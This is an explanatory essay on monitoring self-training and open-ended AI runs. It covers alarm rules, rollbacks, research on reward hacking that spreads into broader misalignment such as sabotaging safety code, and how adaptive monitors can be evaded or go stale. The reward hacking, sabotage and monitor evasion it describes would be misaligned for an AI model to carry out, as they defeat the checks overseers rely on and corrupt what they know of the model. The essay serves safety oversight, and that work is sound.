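The training team can deal with the first four faults, because they mostly waste computation or damage a learner that the team can restore. The last two should automatically freeze the run and go to a reviewer outside the team. The team shouldn't be able to restart the run without that reviewer's agreement, even if the reviewer doesn't reply.

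### An invented run

Bold figures are past their alarm limits.

| Step | Task length (hours) | Same-score groups | Worst fall on an old batch (points) | Reward minus accuracy | Repeated tasks | Requests refused | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 15% | 2 | 0.08 | 22% | 96% | Continue |
| 200 | 1.6 | **54%** | 3 | 0.07 | 25% | 95% | Correct |
| 300 | 1.9 | 18% | **12** | 0.09 | 28% | 96% | Retest, then continue |
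| 400 | 2.0 | 16% | 4 | **0.38** | 31% | 94% | Roll back to 300 |
| 400, second attempt | 2.3 | 17% | 4 | 0.10 | 30% | 94% | Continue |
| 500 | 2.9 | 20% | 5 | 0.09 | 33% | **84%** | Pause, then roll back to 400 |
| 500, second attempt | 2.9 | 19% | 4 | 0.08 | 34% | 93% | Continue |
| 600 | **4.6** | 14% | 4 | 0.08 | 35% | 92% | Pause, then stop |

At step 200, the solver gets every attempt right in most groups, so the team makes the tasks harder. The learner itself is fine, so the team doesn't need to roll back.

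At step 300, the solver seems to have forgotten some geometry. The team tests the same copy on fresh geometry tasks and finds that its score has fallen by only 2 points, so this was a false alarm.

A second sample gives nearly the same result, so the alarm at step 400 is real. The team finds that the gate has been admitting programs whose output depends on the date. They repair the gate and run it over the whole task pool. They also restart training from step 300, because repairing the gate alone would have left the solver with what it had learned from the bad tasks.

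At step 500, the solver's abilities are intact, but it has started agreeing to harmful requests. The run pauses, and a second test confirms the result. The outside reviewer has the team return the run to step 400 and add examples of proper refusals to the training data.

By step 600, growth has sped up. The doubling time was about 350 steps between steps 100 and 500, but it appears to have been about 150 over the last 100 steps. The longest tasks in the test take people 8 hours, so the solver could outgrow the test in about 120 more steps. The reviewer ends the run because a harder test would take six months to build, and without one nobody could tell how capable the solver had become.

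### How many alarms will be false

Suppose the six alarms are independent and each has a 1% chance of going off at a checkpoint when nothing is wrong. Over 200 checkpoints, the expected number of false alarms is

6 × 200 × 0.01 = 12.

Rolling back after every alarm would throw away a lot of good training. Worse, a team that got used to false alarms might start ignoring real ones.

The remedy for false alarms is a confirmation test. If the second test is independent of the first and has the same false-alarm rate, it will confirm only about one false alarm in 100. But it can also miss a real fault. If each test detects a certain lasting fault 80% of the time, the confirmation test will miss that fault 20% of the time.

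| Rule for acting | False alarms in 200 checkpoints | Average number of checkpoints needed to catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One bad test | 12 | 1.25 |
| Two bad tests of the same copy | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| Bad tests at two checkpoints in a row | 0.12 | 2.8 |

When an alarm goes off, retesting the same copy of the model is better than waiting for the next checkpoint. The retest needs fresh tasks, because a badly written question will give the same wrong result twice. The alarms may also share a flaw, such as a broken answer checker, that can cause several false alarms at once.

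Time spent confirming an alarm counts towards the response time in the testing-interval rule, so the growth and safeguard alarms pause the run before anyone confirms them. Those two alarms would cause about four unnecessary pauses in 200 checkpoints. If each confirmation took half a day, the run would lose two days.

A slow decline needs a different kind of alarm. If a model loses 5 points over 20 checkpoints, it loses only a quarter of a point at each one, which no comparison with the previous checkpoint will detect. The overseer should compare each copy with the starting one and keep a running total of the shortfalls. The statistician E. S. Page introduced this method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954:

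new total = max(0, old total + shortfall − 0.5),

where the shortfall is the distance below the expected score, in standard errors. A common choice is to sound the alarm when the total passes 5. Shortfalls of 1, 2, 0.5, 2.2 and 2 give totals of 0.5, 2, 2, 3.7 and 5.2, so the alarm goes off at the fifth checkpoint. None of these readings would have set off a single-test alarm with a 1% error rate, which requires a shortfall of about 2.3.

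If scores fall by one standard error and stay there, the running total and the single test both take about 10 or 11 checkpoints on average to detect the fall. But the running total gives a false alarm about once in 900 checkpoints, compared with once in 100 for the single test. The single test catches large, sudden falls faster, so it makes sense to use both.

### Safety lost while capability rises

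The alarm at step 500 has real precedents. Shao and colleagues tested the Absolute Zero models before and after self-training, in which the models train on Python tasks they write for themselves. The first two measures below are the share of safe responses to harmful requests. The last is the share of 160 requests for malicious code that the model refused.

| Model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
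|---|---|---|---|
| 7B general | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| 14B general | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| 7B coding | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coding | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

After training on data that contained nothing explicitly harmful, the 7B coding model refused only one of the 160 malicious requests, down from 50. The same training made the model better at coding and mathematics, so an overseer who tracked only capability would have seen only improvement.

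All four models got worse on every test in the table, though none was very safe to begin with. The comparison only covers the models before and after this training, so it doesn't show whether invented tasks do more damage than other kinds of further training.

Shao and colleagues also studied how quickly safety declines. They repeated the Absolute Zero training for 200 steps on two 7B models, tested them every 10 steps, and found that safety fell gradually. By contrast, a customer-service agent that learned from a memory of past cases seemed stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it inferred that refunds earn high ratings. Each check used only 10 test queries, so the exact timing is uncertain, but a single event can evidently change such an agent's behaviour.

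A short round of safety training only partly repaired the 7B general model, raising its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64%. Restoring a copy from before the decline is therefore safer than retraining the latest one.

### When cheating spreads

A learner that cheats on its training tasks can also become less trustworthy elsewhere, as Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can run. Models that learned to do this on coding tasks also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals, although nobody had trained them to. When asked to help with code for safety research, one model tried to sabotage it 12% of the time.

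In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same pattern with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct program would fail, and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. Their scores on tests of misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail or framing a colleague, rose as the cheating began, while scores did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

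Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable kept its misalignment score about as low as that of models that never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same effect. It may occur because the model then doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. But another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit, so an overseer shouldn't rely on this remedy.

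They also tried to prevent the problem by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers appeared to reflect this view, even in debates and under hostile prompts. Yet after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't seen the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

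Asking a model about its attitudes is therefore a poor way to predict what further training will do to it. An overseer who finds a solver cheating should treat the cheating as a safety alarm, even if the affected tasks are trivial. After fixing the checker, the overseer should return to a copy of the solver saved before the cheating began and run the safety tests on it.

### Control and creativity

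Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search is useful because it is indirect, and hard to control for the same reason. Specifying in advance exactly what the learner should do would therefore make the search less useful. They distinguish between what the designer wants, what the system rewards, and what the resulting agent pursues. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced humans who pursue things like sweet food, which once helped them survive and can now make them ill.

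Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that are trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and publish everything, so it will probably discover a lot, including new weapons. The other has a central agency that controls what everyone works on, which is safer but could prevent the breakthrough. The researchers don't know how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk, and they offer few firm recommendations.

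They also point out that much of what people value, such as art and justice, came from pursuing goals other than reproduction. A designer might therefore want agents to outgrow the rewards that shaped them, which conflicts with the usual aim of AI safety. But an overseer can't count on agents changing for the better, and from the outside a good change may look much like a bad one.

One of their proposed experiments, useful during a pause, is to train a system for a while, make several copies with different random seeds, and see how far they diverge. In the invented run, the reviewer could make five copies from step 400 and train each for another 100 steps. If all five stop refusing harmful requests, the training setup is probably the cause, and rolling back alone won't help. If only one does, chance played a larger part. This experiment would be unwise after a growth alarm because it trains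 the learner further.

### Risks and budgets for open-ended systems

Sheth and colleagues argue that developers need to deal with such problems before they deploy open-ended AI widely. They list seven risks:

1. The system is hard to predict.
2. It gives up control for creativity, so its guidance needs constant updating.
3. Its values can drift, because nobody specifies them as a fixed objective.
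4. Its results are hard to trace or reproduce.
5. It may use a lot of computation before it produces anything useful.
6. It may change society faster than people can adapt.
7. It can't maximise speed, novelty and safety at once.

The first three mean that a safety certificate can expire. If R_t(A) is the harm that an observer at time t expects from an output A, and ε is the most harm the overseer will accept, certification fails when

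R_t(A₁) ≤ ε but R_t(A₂) > ε,

where A₂ comes later than A₁. Testing today's outputs tells the overseer little about much later ones.

The seventh risk is less convincing as Sheth and colleagues state it. They write that improving any two of the three necessarily makes the third worse. But in Pu and colleagues' experiments, no run with a leaky data gate did better than the run with a strict one, so strictness did not worsen the overall result in that case. Safety often trades off against speed, but an overseer should measure the trade-off instead of assuming it.

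One proposal is a complexity budget, which limits how much outputs can change from one to the next so that people can keep up. The budget needs a cap on the total change as well as on each step. If tasks can become 5% more complex at every checkpoint, they can be about 11 times as complex after 50 checkpoints. The budget also needs a measure of complexity that the task proposer can't game by padding tasks.

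They also recommend layered review, in which monitors that need few resources check everything and pass suspicious cases to monitors that need more. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| Stage | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Stronger monitor: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 81 | 100 | 181 |

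People then have to read 181 outputs instead of 100,000, but they never see the other 19 harmful ones. To find out what the monitors miss, they should also read a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

### Overseers that evolve with the learner

A fixed monitor can become outdated as the learner changes, so Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that adapt with the learner and may be open-ended themselves. J-Zero gives some support for this idea, since retraining its judge every round worked better than freezing it. But if the learner gains by getting past the overseer and the overseer gains by catching it, the two are in competitive coevolution and can fail in the same ways as any other competing pair.

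A learner and an overseer trained against each other can disengage if the learner gets everything past the overseer. The overseer then has no successes to learn from, and the lack of alarms looks like a good result. They can cycle if the overseer keeps learning to catch the latest trick and forgetting earlier ones. They can also stagnate if the learner produces only bland outputs that are easy to approve, which leaves the overseer with a near-perfect record and no practice on difficult cases.

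Because of the Red Queen effect, a steady catch rate against the current learner doesn't show whether an adaptive monitor is getting better or worse. The overseer should test the monitor on a fixed set of planted violations that neither side trains on. If its catch rate on that set falls from 90% to 60%, a steady rate against the current learner is little evidence that the monitor still works well. The overseer should also archive the learner's old tricks and regularly retest the monitor on them. It helps to keep the original monitor running alongside the new one and have people review cases where the two monitors' results differ.

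The simplest precaution is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the learner's reward, so that the monitor adapts to the learner but the learner isn't trained to beat it. Some pressure to evade the monitor remains, because a team that rolls back every copy the monitor flags is still selecting for copies it doesn't flag.

### Objections to putting safety first

Sheth and colleagues discuss three opposing views. The first is that groups of agents may come to cooperate and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a longer or less restricted one. The history of coevolution supports this reply, since learners that stop challenging each other can end up in a stable but mediocre state.

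The second view is that open-ended methods make AI safer by finding weaknesses. Adversaries trained against KataGo provide good evidence for this, since they found flaws that had not shown up in millions of ordinary games. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit and recommend using such methods to test other systems, but say safety analysis is still needed.

The third objection is that constraints may not work and may delay valuable discoveries. In response, the paper says it is calling for early analysis of the risks, not a broad restriction on development. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because alarms and reviews take time and nobody has shown that the proposed safeguards would hold in a system that keeps changing. Several of the paper's examples also come from ordinary software agents that lost an instruction or had insecure add-ons, so they are weak evidence about open-ended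 AI.

The objection is strongest for research in a closed simulation, where a failure does little harm. It is much weaker for a system that can act in the outside world or is approaching a dangerous capability.

### What companies and the EU require

Company safety frameworks mostly cover whole models or a company's overall progress, not individual training runs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles in a way that is plausibly due to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If effective computation normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubled progress would mean about 81-fold growth in a year.

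The second test warns late about problems in a single run, because it compares current progress with a baseline covering at least three generations of models, and self-play can change a model in days.

The policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days after Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Neither deadline depends on how far a training run has progressed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, does cover monitoring during training and a review before internal use.

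Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had stricter written commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability. Anthropic now promises to delay only under certain conditions, such as having a clear lead over its competitors, though it can still choose to pause in other cases. It argues that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace.

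The policy's history also shows how hard it is to set an alarm below a limit. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it hadn't designed some of its tests to provide the sixfold safety margin its policy mentioned, because its methods couldn't predict margins with confidence. It also lengthened the time between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "high" level when it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. One sign of the "critical" level is that, for several months, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI says it would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

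Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, sets one critical level for substantially accelerating AI progress and another for fully automating the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The testing-interval rule follows the same reasoning. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

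The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a duty to test during training. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks developers of the most capable models to run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, based for example on time, training computation or stage of development. It lists self-improvement and automated AI research among the capabilities to consider, but companies set their own thresholds.

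Anthropic is preparing a policy on the speed of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would include audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei also announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A pause in releases protects the public from a new model, but it doesn't by itself stop training. Overseers should specify whether a stopping rule applies to release, internal use or training, because runaway growth can happen before anyone outside the company sees the model.

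### Outside assessors

Outside reviewers are best placed when they can see a run while it is happening. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

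OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions can still matter a great deal, as they did in METR's October assessment of research speed at Anthropic. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem for the company's own risk reports. If a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they say publicly whether they agree with the redactions. They cannot stop the company from going ahead, however. Anthropic's chief executive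 and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

Assessors of a self-play run would need the saved copies, the rejected tasks and the complete logs, because a summary written by the training team could leave out the faults the assessors are looking for. They could also hold the sealed test set and choose which checkpoints to test without telling the team in advance. Requests to delay a report are a particular problem when capability is growing quickly. If capability doubles every two weeks, a report that appears two months late describes a learner with about a sixteenth of the current one's capability. Any agreement with outside assessors should therefore let them raise an alarm immediately with someone who has the authority to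 freeze the run, even if the public report comes later.
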